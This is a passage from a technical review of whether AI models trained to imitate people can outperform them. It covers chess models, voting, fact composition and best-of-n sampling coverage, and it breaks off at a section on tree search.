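Zhang and colleagues think that ChessFormer 1500 failed because its training data were less diverse. They say a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in this way. If so, 2000 players are better because they know things that most 1500 players don't, and a vote among 1500 players couldn't supply that knowledge.

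They tested this by measuring how much players disagreed. For each common position, they calculated the normalised entropy of the moves that people had played:

$$H=\frac{-\sum_y f(y)\,\log_2 f(y)}{\log_2 n}$$

f(y) is the share of players who chose move y, and n is the number of legal moves. The entropy is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. Average entropy fell as the training set's cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. These averages come from a million games sampled from each training set and cover only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 2,700 to 3,200 per set.

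That fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. Entropy is zero when everyone finds the right move and also when everyone makes the same blunder, so it can't show whether the remaining mistakes are shared. Stronger players might agree more often just because more of them are right. The measure also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

The limit could instead lie in the model. All three ChessFormers ended up at about the same strength, as one would expect if a network of this size, trained for this long and without being shown the board, can't play much better than 1500 whatever games it is trained on. Karvonen's post gives some support for this. He trained similar networks on games by Stockfish at full strength and on Lichess games, mostly by players rated between 1550 and 1930. One network with 50 million parameters played at about 1300 after a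 day of training and reached 1500 after a few more days. His ratings are not on quite the same scale, but the model seems to have been weaker than most of the players it learned from.

A model's size also affects how well it plays. In his 2024 paper, Karvonen compared a 16-layer network with an 8-layer one, both trained on the same games for the same number of passes. The larger network won 64% of its games against Stockfish's weakest level, and the smaller one won 46%. Training a larger ChessFormer on the games capped at a rating of 1500 would help show which explanation is right.

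There is also evidence that the mistakes of players rated 1500 are scattered enough for voting to help. Maia is a family of nine networks, each trained to predict the moves of Lichess players at one level, from 1100 to 1900. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that all nine play above the level they were trained on. They compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players who average out one another's odd mistakes. According to Zhang and colleagues, Maia 1100, which was trained on players rated 1100–1200, plays at about 1500, and this was the main inspiration for their own study.

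If Maia 1500 also plays above its level, then a lack of diversity among 1500 players can't be the whole reason that ChessFormer 1500 failed to. The comparison is inexact because each Maia learned from a narrow band of ratings, while ChessFormer 1500's data also included all weaker players, whose votes may have made it play worse. Maia is also given the position when it predicts a move, while ChessFormer has to reconstruct the board from text.

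Maia's predictions also give a rough idea of how many mistakes people share. Anderson and colleagues found that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than 25% of the time. If Maia's prediction is the most popular move at that level, a vote would repeat over a quarter of these blunders. The Maia networks do still make many human-like blunders.

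### A test with independent mistakes

In chess, researchers can't control how much the players' mistakes overlap. Abreu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the chess study, could control this in their world of fictional facts, which the language model could not already know. They created each simulated expert's mistakes by randomly and independently replacing items in the true facts with others of the same type, such as one country with another.

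The experts then wrote ten million short paragraphs, which Abreu and colleagues used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature.

The number of experts was important. With 100 experts, about 20 give the right answer to a typical question. If the other 80 spread their answers over 50 wrong options, each wrong option gets fewer than two votes on average, so the right answer wins easily. With only five experts, two or more give the right answer to just 26% of questions. If wrong answers never coincide and ties are settled at random, the vote is right about 34% of the time, which is better than any one expert but far from 80%.

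The experiment shows that a language model can extract a vote from text that contains no vote counts, even when four out of five statements on a typical fact are false. It doesn't show how often this works on real text, because the errors were made independent by design. Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions.

The evidence from real language is weaker. Zhang and colleagues also tested several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures improved the scores, but the researchers didn't compare the models with the best of the people who wrote the training text, so the test doesn't show that the models surpassed their demonstrators.

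### What removing errors cannot do

The effect is well established outside language models. Zhang and colleagues connect it to ensembling, which combines several predictors so that their errors cancel out, and they cite earlier work in which diverse teams of Go programs beat teams of stronger but more similar programs. Their new finding is that ordinary training on human data, followed by a change in one sampling setting, has much the same effect.

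This also limits what the method can find. If the model has learned its demonstrators' habits accurately, at zero temperature it chooses the move they would make most often. It won't choose a move that only one player in a thousand would find, however good that move is, and lowering the temperature makes such a move even less likely to appear. The game as a whole can still be new. In a random sample of 100 games by Karvonen's model, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth move. But a new game can consist entirely of ordinary moves, and a player who avoids blunders for 40 moves in a row can beat opponents who know just as much.

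Zhang and colleagues write that their results are not evidence that a model can produce new solutions that a human expert could not devise. They also write that a low temperature removed errors without leading to any new abstract reasoning.

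## Can a model combine knowledge that no single person had?

Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways an imitator can beat its best demonstrator, neither of which resembles voting. In skill selection, people write more about what they know, so the model learns a lawyer's answers to legal questions and a cryptographer's answers to questions about codes. In skill generalisation, the model combines facts known by different people to answer a question that none of them could.

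### Learning each subject from the people who know it

An exact imitator earns only the average score if everyone contributes equally on every question. When people choose their subjects, the mixture changes from question to question. Let g(i|x) be the probability that a text about question x comes from person i. The model then learns

$$\bar f(y|x)=\sum_i g(i|x)\,f_i(y|x)$$

Suppose there are two experts, a and b, and write $r_x(f_a)$ for a's expected score on question x. Abreu and colleagues prove that an exact imitator can beat both experts only if, on average over the test questions,

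$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big]>0$$

For the model to beat both $a$ and $b$, whoever is better at a question must, on balance, also write more about it. The model differs from $a$ only when it gives $b$'s answer, so its average lead over $a$ is $\mathbb{E}_x[g(b|x)(r_x(f_b)-r_x(f_a))]$. Its lead over $b$ is the same expression with $a$ and $b$ swapped. Both leads must be positive, so their sum, which is the expression in the condition above, must be positive too.

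For example, suppose a lawyer scores 90% on law and 30% on cryptography, a cryptographer scores the reverse, and half the test is on each field. Each of them scores 60% overall. The model's score at a temperature of 1 depends on who wrote the text:

| Share of each field's text written by its specialist | Value of the expression | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 90% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 78% |
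| 50% | 0 | 60% |
| 20% | −0.36 | 42% |

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better in both fields, the expression could still be positive, but every answer taken from the cryptographer would make the model perform worse than the lawyer.

To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the 54,500 facts of their fictional world into 5,000 clusters, which served as fields. Each simulated expert knew the same share of the facts overall, either 1% or 10%, but was more accurate in some fields than in others. A parameter α set how far the experts kept to what they knew. An expert who was right about a share s of a field included each fact from it with probability

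$$p=\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$$

At α = 1, experts never wrote about fields in which they knew nothing. At α = 0.8, the lowest value in the experiment, they wrote about 20% of the facts in such fields and got all of them wrong. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy at both levels of knowledge, and accuracy rose with α. A small group can't achieve this, because ten experts who each know 1% of the facts know at most 10% between them.

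The experiment is less informative about misconceptions that many people share, which are the problem selection is meant to solve. The experts' wrong facts seem to have been random replacements for the correct ones, as in the voting experiment, so some of the gain below α = 1 probably came from errors cancelling out.

On real subjects, the people who write most are not always the best informed. Cunningham gives conspiracy theories and astrology as examples. In 2023, he asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos, and it listed them as if they were facts. In his mathematical model, if two people each write down a guess on every question, the imitator learns roughly the average of their beliefs, so it does worse than each person on the questions that person had studied.

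Experts may not need to produce most of the training data if the model can distinguish them from non-experts. In *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data*, Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) trained transformers on simulated interactions between an expert and a novice in a navigation task. Models that could represent the two as different agents behaved like the expert even when the data contained little expert behaviour.

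### Questions that no demonstrator could answer

To study generalisation, Abreu and colleagues used two-hop questions, which require two facts in sequence. In their fictional world, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and Morrathis Voidstrider is its head of government. If one expert knows only the first fact and another knows only the second, neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died.

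In one experiment, researchers trained a Llama model with a billion parameters on six million paragraphs of single facts. To teach it the form of the task, they also trained it on 80,000 two-hop facts, which combine two single facts, each within one expert's field. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly. It scored 34% on two-hop questions that crossed fields, compared with about 20% for always guessing the most common answer of the right type.

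Accuracy depended on how varied the training data were. It fell steadily as the researchers removed two-hop examples. Rewriting the single facts in several styles raised accuracy from 34% to 37%, but rephrasing the two-hop facts had no effect. The largest gain came from letting the model write the intermediate answer before the final one, which raised accuracy to over 60%. Once the model has written "Galadron Abyss", one specialist could answer the remaining question, so the model only has to select that specialist's knowledge rather than generalise.

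Abreu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect composition. A model that memorises its two-hop examples needs one entry for each, while a model that looks up two single facts in turn needs only the single facts and some fixed machinery. If training favours the simplest solution that fits the data, the model should switch to composing once

$$|D|\ge |F^{(1)}|+\kappa$$

Here |D| is the number of two-hop examples, |F⁽¹⁾| is the number of single facts, and κ is the complexity of the machinery. The experiment had 80,000 examples and at most 54,500 single facts, so by this argument the model should have answered nearly every question, unless κ is very large. It answered about a third, so the argument leaves out something important about how transformers learn.

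### Do language models join facts from different documents?

One possible obstacle is that a transformer runs through its layers in a fixed order. If it stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, it has already passed that layer by the time it needs the second fact. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tried to remove this obstacle by forcing the two kinds of fact into the right layers, but the model still failed to combine the facts.

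In the main experiment, four models, including GPT-4o, learned who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. They were then asked where a person's spouse was born. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models usually succeeded if they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. They could answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same document, or if one was a real fact from pretraining. For example, a model taught that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created his favourite language.

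In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For some of these people, the training text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. On new two-hop questions about those people, the best model scored 78%. For people who had appeared only in separate biographies, no model scored above 2%, although the models had learned most of the single facts. The models had apparently learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of joining facts.

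Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found much the same in a standard transformer, which answered almost no two-hop questions if the linking entity had never appeared in a two-hop example. A modified design answered them almost perfectly when it was trained to predict only the answers. When it was trained to predict every token, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then declined. Scale alone doesn't quickly solve the problem either. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, had to combine facts stated in the prompt. The best scored about 50% on a question where guessing scores 33%.

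Commercial models do better with real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked two-hop questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. He chose facts that are unlikely to appear together, and the models had to answer without written reasoning. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% right when given meaningless filler text, which allowed more computation before it answered, and 46% without it. It scored 34% on three-hop questions and close to chance on four-hop ones. Greenblatt mentions a small chance that Gemini used hidden reasoning. Gemini was also trained with rewards, so its results don't isolate what imitation achieves.

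Part of the conflict comes from how researchers teach the facts. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. About half the time, the models could combine two facts they already knew. After ordinary fine-tuning on a changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship, they could combine it with a second fact only about 30% of the time. The models had learned to say the new country's name, but their middle layers, where they look up the second fact, still represented the old country. Training that corrected this representation raised accuracy to 62–71%.

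Experiments that teach facts by fine-tuning probably understate what models can do with facts from pretraining. But Karmim and colleagues' models were trained on the facts during pretraining and still failed, so fine-tuning can't fully explain the failures, at least in small models. Models combine facts much more reliably when they write out their reasoning, and a model that only imitates people can do this because people often write out their steps.

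All of these tests also specify which facts the model should join, whereas a scientist usually has to find out which ones fit together. The fictional world's 54,500 facts form about 1.5 billion pairs, of which roughly one in 10,000 corresponds to a two-hop fact in the experiment.

### Arguments that imitators can go further

Cunningham distinguishes between beating every person overall and beating the best person on each question. He calls the latter "super-strong" superhuman performance. Of his five mechanisms, averaging out noise and drawing on specialists can only make a model better than every person overall. To be super-strong, a model must interpolate between people, start from better assumptions about the world than they do, or exploit their tacit knowledge.

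His example of interpolation works like a machine with three switches. Each switch adds a fixed amount to the output when on and subtracts the same amount when off. With all three on, the output is 8. One person also knows that turning off only the second switch gives 4, and another knows that turning off only the third gives 6. Neither can predict the output with both off, but a model that learns from both people can work out that it is 4 + 6 − 8 = 2.

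In 2023, Cunningham had no clear example of a factual question that a language model could answer but no human could. His closest example was GPT-3, which could answer questions in Catalan, a language that made up only 0.02% of its training text, presumably including some that no Catalan speaker could answer. He also had no clear case of a language model benefiting from better assumptions, and his evidence on tacit knowledge came from models trained on human ratings, which goes beyond imitation.

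*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* argues that a model could learn better assumptions than people had, using an example much like Cunningham's astronomical records. A model trained to predict the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe's next recorded position of Mars would have a lower loss if it worked out the laws of the planet's motion, which Brahe never did. The argument is sound because some human text records observations of the world and not only opinions. But a model can also predict well from rules that only fit the observed orbits, and according to the same essay, language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Cunningham adds that such knowledge might be hard to notice, because a model asked where Venus will be might answer as a person would, and reveal what it has learned only when it continues an observer's log.

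The essay also argues that a model could learn general human skills and then use them faster and with fewer mistakes. Small improvements in accuracy matter a great deal in long arguments. Someone who gets each step right 98% of the time completes 40 steps without a mistake 45% of the time, and at 99.5% per step this rises to 82%. The essay's examples are weaker evidence, because neither system learned by imitation alone. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched through moves much faster than its programmers could, but it didn't learn to do so by imitating them. AlphaGo learned from self-play as well as from human games.

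Participants in an online debate have suggested that a large model trained to imitate people might contain a superhuman reasoner whose output is limited to human level. On this view, the simplest way for the model to represent many people's writing could be as one idealised reasoner plus a list of each group's errors and gaps. The right prompt or a little further training might then remove the errors. The person who proposed this called it speculative. A more modest claim, that a large model has memorised more than any person, is plainly true. One participant thought it likely that some method could eventually draw on all of this knowledge, and another replied that perhaps no single prompt could.

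The two-hop results favour the more cautious view, because they show that a model can know two facts and still fail to use them together. There is less support for the idea that a model contains a hidden superhuman reasoner. To predict a weak chess player's blunder, a model needs to know which bad moves are tempting, but it often doesn't need to know the best move.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a related argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that if a network is good enough, one can ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from data about ordinary people, because predicting their words well requires understanding the thoughts and circumstances behind them. A model with that understanding, he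 said, could work out how someone with a new combination of characteristics would behave, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

### Extrapolation without data

Sutskever's argument is most convincing when the imagined person combines traits that real people have, such as one scientist's knowledge and another's patience. It is less convincing when the imagined person has far greater mental ability than anyone alive. The training data contain nothing written by such a person, so training never corrects a wrong guess about what they would write. The data do contain ordinary people's portrayals of geniuses, and a good predictor might imitate those instead.

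In the three-switch example, the answer of 2 is right only if the switches act independently. If turning off two at once jams the machine, the output could be 0, yet both people's observations would be the same. A model that predicts 2 and one that predicts 0 fit the training data equally well, so only a model's built-in assumptions determine which answer it gives.

Models can stay just as fluent when their assumptions fail. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese that explained the internet in terms of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas. When asked whether a cat could be emperor, it answered yes and went on to discuss filial piety. The model is too small to tell us much about what the largest ones can do, but its answers show that confidence isn't evidence of sound extrapolation.

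In a second interview with Patel, in 2025, Sutskever himself suggested that inadequate generalisation could help explain why models do better on tests than in real use. A more direct test would be to train a model on old texts and ask it about later discoveries. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model that would suit this, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931.

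## Can selection find an answer that the prior almost never gives?

Lowering the temperature makes a model's most common answers more common, whereas selection can return an answer that appears in one sample out of thousands. Selection is therefore a more promising way to reach solutions that few people would write. It can still miss such a solution for three reasons. The prior may give it a probability of exactly zero, it may be too rare to appear in any practical number of samples, or it may appear but lose to a worse answer that the selector scores more highly. The third failure depends mainly on the selector. Of the two that depend on the prior, rarity matters far more than zero probability.

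### Why almost no answer is impossible

A language model's support is so wide because of the softmax function, which turns a score $z_i$ for each token into a probability:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A language model uses an exponential to compute each token's probability, so that probability is always greater than zero. The probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model gives some probability to every finite string, including every correct proof short enough for it to write. For this reason *BOReFT* (2026), a paper on steering language models, calls coverage trivial when it is measured by support alone, meaning only by whether an answer has nonzero probability.

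When a solution has exactly zero chance of being sampled, the cause is usually the sampler. A sampler that cuts off the least likely tokens, as the Codex sampler did, will never produce a solution that needs one of them. But developers can change that setting, so it doesn't limit what the prior contains.

An answer can have a non-zero probability that is still too small for sampling to find it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a program that picks tokens at random would produce a particular 100-token answer once in 10<sup>500</sup> tries. A model that gives each of those tokens a probability of 90% would produce it once in about 38,000 tries, so selecting from a trained model can be practical. The odds improve further when many different strings count as correct, because their probabilities add up.

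### What a rare answer costs

If each sample is right with probability $p$, $n$ independent samples all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$. The search always makes a first draw, and with probability $1-p$ that draw fails and the search starts over. The average number of draws until the first success, $E$, therefore satisfies $E=1+(1-p)E$, which gives $E=1/p$. When $p$ is small, $1/p$ draws find the answer only about 63% of the time, and a 95% chance of success takes about $3/p$ draws.

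Best-of-n also has a limit that even a perfect selector can't remove. It can return only an answer it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given answer in n tries is at most n times its probability under the prior. Selection can therefore make an answer at most n times more likely. In bits, where each bit is a doubling, the gain is at most $\log_2 n$, which is about 10 bits for a thousand samples, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. Raising this limit by one bit takes twice as many samples.

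*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a slightly tighter limit on the average shift, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the best of $n$ samples, it is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$ nats, or about 18.5 bits for a million samples.

### A solution of a hundred steps

Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right with probability one half. A whole attempt then succeeds with probability $2^{-100}$, so finding the solution takes about $10^{30}$ attempts on average. At a billion attempts per second, that would take about 40 trillion years. Selecting from a million samples provides only about 20 of the 100 bits needed.

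Now suppose that a checker can tell whether each step is right before the model writes the next one. The program redraws each step until it passes, then moves on. Each step takes two draws on average, so the whole solution takes about 200 and would very rarely need more than 250. The table shows what happens when the checks come only every m steps. Each stretch of m steps then takes $2^m$ attempts on average, and there are 100/m stretches.

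| Steps between checks | Attempts at a stretch, in total | Steps written, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 640 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 102,400 |
| 20 | about 5 million | about 105 million |
| 50 | about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about 10<sup>17</sup> |
| 100 | about 10<sup>30</sup> | about 10<sup>32</sup> |

Even one check every ten steps makes the search easy for a computer. If step i is right with probability $p_i$, the average number of whole attempts needed is the product of all the $1/p_i$. With a check at every step, the average number of single-step draws needed is their sum. Stepwise checking can therefore find a whole solution that the prior almost never gives, as long as no single step is too rare. If one of the hundred steps had a probability of one in a trillion, the search would still need about a trillion draws at that step.

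The example also assumes that the checker can tell whether a partial solution can still be completed. This is a strong assumption, because a valid line in a proof may not help complete it. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) shows that even simple tasks, such as producing text that fits a fixed pattern, can be intractable without a checker. A checker that can tell whether a partial text can still be completed may make them tractable.

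Such checkers are hard to build. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) points out that calculating the ideal guide exactly is usually intractable, so people use a rule of thumb or train a model to estimate it. Small errors then compound over many steps. If the checker in the example passed 1% of wrong steps, only 37% of finished solutions would be correct at every step. If it passed 10%, only about one in 14,000 would be.

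Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a general version of the contrast between 10<sup>30</sup> and 200. For an output of H steps, the computation needed to sample whole outputs can grow as $2^H$ or faster, even when no single step requires more than a factor of two. In one of their examples, the guide's estimates arrive a step late, so a program can use them only if it can go back and change the step it has already taken. Rohatgi and colleagues built a sampler that sometimes erases its latest step, and it did better than simpler methods on several measures in tasks such as writing balanced brackets and Python test cases.

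Tree search can find rare answers largely for the same reason. The value function approximately checks each partial line of play, and the program can return to an earlier position when a line looks bad. Stepwise improvement applies similar checks to finished outputs. The program keeps its best candidate, tries variations on it, and adopts any that score higher. Because each improvement is checked before the program builds on it, the final result can be far rarer under the prior than anything the program could have drawn in a single attempt.

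Selection can find an answer that the prior almost never gives only if the score gives partial credit. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, though they used reward training instead of selection. The target was a 14-word film quotation. When only the complete quotation earned a reward, a model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so, but one that started at about 0.5% never did. When the reward was based on closeness to the target, training could teach behaviour that the original model practically never showed.

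If every step is easy, selection can find a long answer that a model would almost never produce in a single attempt. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system based on language models solved the 20-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. A model that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would succeed in about one attempt in 10<sup>456</sup>. The system instead chose each move by a vote among samples. Voting worked without an outside checker because the right move was reliably the most popular one. This is unlikely to be true for a step that requires a new idea.

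In research mathematics, the pieces of a solution can also be much more common than the full solution. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki analysed 11 attempts at one problem in arithmetic algebraic geometry. Only one was correct, but together they covered most of the solution space.

### How coverage grows in practice

Problems vary in difficulty, so p varies across the problems in a test. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early measurements, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. The models are now old, but the range of sample sizes is still unusually wide. Its benchmarks include CodeContests (competitive programming problems), MATH (mathematics word problems) and SWE-bench Lite (real software faults to fix).

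| Model | Test | Coverage with one sample | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

The last row shows that selection fails when correct answers are too rare to appear among the samples. The Pythia models gave every correct program some probability, but 10,000 samples per problem never produced one. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code.

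The 57% on MATH is less impressive than it looks, because a sample counted as right if its final answer matched, and a model can guess a short answer by luck. The same problem affects *MATH-Beyond* (2025), which reports that many open base models solve nearly all of two standard mathematics tests when they get 1,024 draws per question. One of the tests is the AIME 2024 competition, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would include the right answer on a given question 64% of the time. Coverage is stronger evidence for programs and formal proofs, which are much harder to get right by accident.

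Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rose by a similar amount each time they multiplied the number of samples by ten. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this was odd. If each sample solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ samples fail is $(1 - p)^k$, which falls exponentially as $k$ grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found this exponential fall on each problem separately. Across a whole test, however, the negative logarithm of coverage fell only as a power of the number of samples, $k^{-b}$. Once most problems are solved, this quantity is close to the share of problems left unsolved.

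The explanation is that a few very hard problems dominate the average. Suppose that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after k samples is then

$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

After 99 samples, 1% of problems remain unsolved, and cutting that share to 0.1% takes ten times as many samples. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the unsolved share follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. If b is one third, halving the unsolved share takes eight times as many samples.

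A test's average success rate is therefore a poor guide to what more sampling will achieve. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting the average into $1-(1-p)^n$ overstates coverage whenever problems differ in difficulty. The three Codex exercises have success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. Their average of 36% would imply 99% coverage after ten samples, but the true figure is 63%.

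Forecasting coverage at large budgets is difficult for the same reason. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues show in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) that a simple curve fitted to the first few samples can follow a trend that later fades. They instead fitted a distribution of problem difficulties and drew more samples for the hardest problems. Their forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results from 10,000 samples per problem.

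Any such forecast requires an assumption about problems the model has not yet solved. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that n samples per problem cannot by themselves determine coverage for more than n samples, however many problems the test has. With one sample per problem, for example, a score of 50% could mean that the model solves every problem half the time, or that it always solves half of them and never the rest. With ten samples, coverage would be 99.9% in the first case and 50% in the second.

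With N samples per problem, the outcome depends mostly on problems with success rates near 1/N. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) drew 1,024 responses per question before and after training by reward. The questions that went from no correct responses to at least one, or the reverse, had success rates of about 1/1,024.

More recent models show the same slowing on harder problems. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, each doubling of the number of runs added fewer newly solved problems for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and the share of problems solved at least once seemed likely to level off below 50%. After 32 runs, Epoch AI picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran it 100 more times on each, without a single success. But 132 failures in a row on one problem are quite compatible with a success rate of 1% or 2%, so the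 result doesn't show whether a problem needs a few hundred samples or 10<sup>30</sup>.

Faulty questions may also have caused some of the apparent ceiling. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the June 2026 update that addressed them. On the corrected version of the hardest tier, GPT-5 scores 22% and the best model now scores 100%, according to Epoch AI's results page *GPT-5*. So the ceiling did not apply to AI in general. But this doesn't show that GPT-5 would have passed it with more samples, because the later models were trained differently.

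Repeated sampling can still match a system that is only somewhat stronger. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of the problems in the hardest tier, matching GPT-5.4 Pro's score.

Newer figures are harder to compare because developers no longer all count a "sample" the same way. On the forum for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, Rute (2026) pointed out that some developers count a whole run of an agent as one attempt even if it calls language models thousands of times. The reported number of attempts can therefore differ greatly between two similar provers with similar computing budgets. An agent may also check and revise its work during a run, so its success is weak evidence of how often the prior alone would produce the solution.

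### A theory of what selection can reach

Since 2025, a group of theorists that includes Dylan Foster and Audrey Huang has tried to work out which property of a model predicts whether selection will succeed. They also call it coverage, but they mean a property of the prior, namely how much probability it gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it by comparing the model $\hat\pi$ with a source of good answers $\pi$:

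$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)}\ge N\right]$$

The "coverage profile" is the share of the source's answers that the model gives at least N times less often than the source does. A low value is good, because an answer that is N times rarer takes N times as many draws to find. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N with about N draws falls short of the source by roughly this share, so good coverage is necessary and sufficient for selection to work.

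Two models can have the same value of the usual training loss even if one needs far more draws to find certain answers. Suppose one model makes all of the source's answers ten times rarer, while another reproduces 99% of them at the right frequency but makes the remaining 1% 10<sup>100</sup> times rarer. The loss reflects the average logarithm of the ratio between the source's probabilities and the model's, which is the same for both. A modest number of extra draws makes up for the first model's lower probabilities, but no feasible number would recover the answers that the second model almost never gives. In an experiment on a graph puzzle, the loss-based measure kept improving during training while the coverage profile sometimes got worse, and the profile predicted success better at large N.

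Ordinary training nevertheless tends to produce good coverage. If a model makes an observed text N times too rare, its loss on that text is $\log N$ higher than the true distribution's, so a model with a low loss on its training texts can't make many of them far too rare. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that coverage can therefore become good with far less data than the loss on whole sequences, which tends to grow with their length.

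Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use a simpler measure, the average number of draws needed to get a best answer:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p(x)}\right]$$

Best-of-N then fails with probability at most C/N. For the three Codex exercises, the average waits are 1.1, 5.9 and 200 draws, so C, their mean, is 69. Almost all of that comes from the hardest exercise, which therefore largely determines how many samples are needed. With 1,000 samples, the bound on failure is 6.9%, well above the actual rate of about 0.2%. The same paper proves that some methods of training by reward can make a model's coverage exponentially worse even while its average reward rises.

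Answers that the prior rarely gives are even harder to find when the scorer makes errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst case every selection method falls short of the best answers by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. Here C measures how much rarer those answers are under the prior, and ε is the scorer's typical error on the prior's outputs. If C is 10,000, an error of 0.01 can leave the selected answer a quarter of a point below the best ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

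If an algorithm has to sample whole answers, better design can't remove the need for many samples when good answers are rare. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies algorithms that can use a model only by drawing samples from it. Good exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that someone has to score, but the minimum number of samples still depends on coverage, which is how much probability the model gives to the target answers. The exception is when staying close to the prior is part of the goal and limits how rare the target answers can be.

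These results are less informative about answers that no demonstrator would give. Chen, Huang and colleagues assume that the training data already contain good answers with some minimum frequency, such as 10%, and prove that the model inherits them. Their guarantee doesn't cover a solution that nobody has written, though such a solution may consist of steps that people often take. Foster and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions about the model, an algorithm that explores step by step can depend on coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers.

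## What happens when tree search is guided by a policy that imitates human players?

Tree search can make a policy that imitates human players much stronger. The best-known example is the Go program AlphaGo, but its value function was trained on games it played against itself. When every learned part is trained on human games, search seems to raise the policy to roughly the level of the players it imitates. There is much less evidence that it surpasses the best of them.

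### Strong players are harder to imitate

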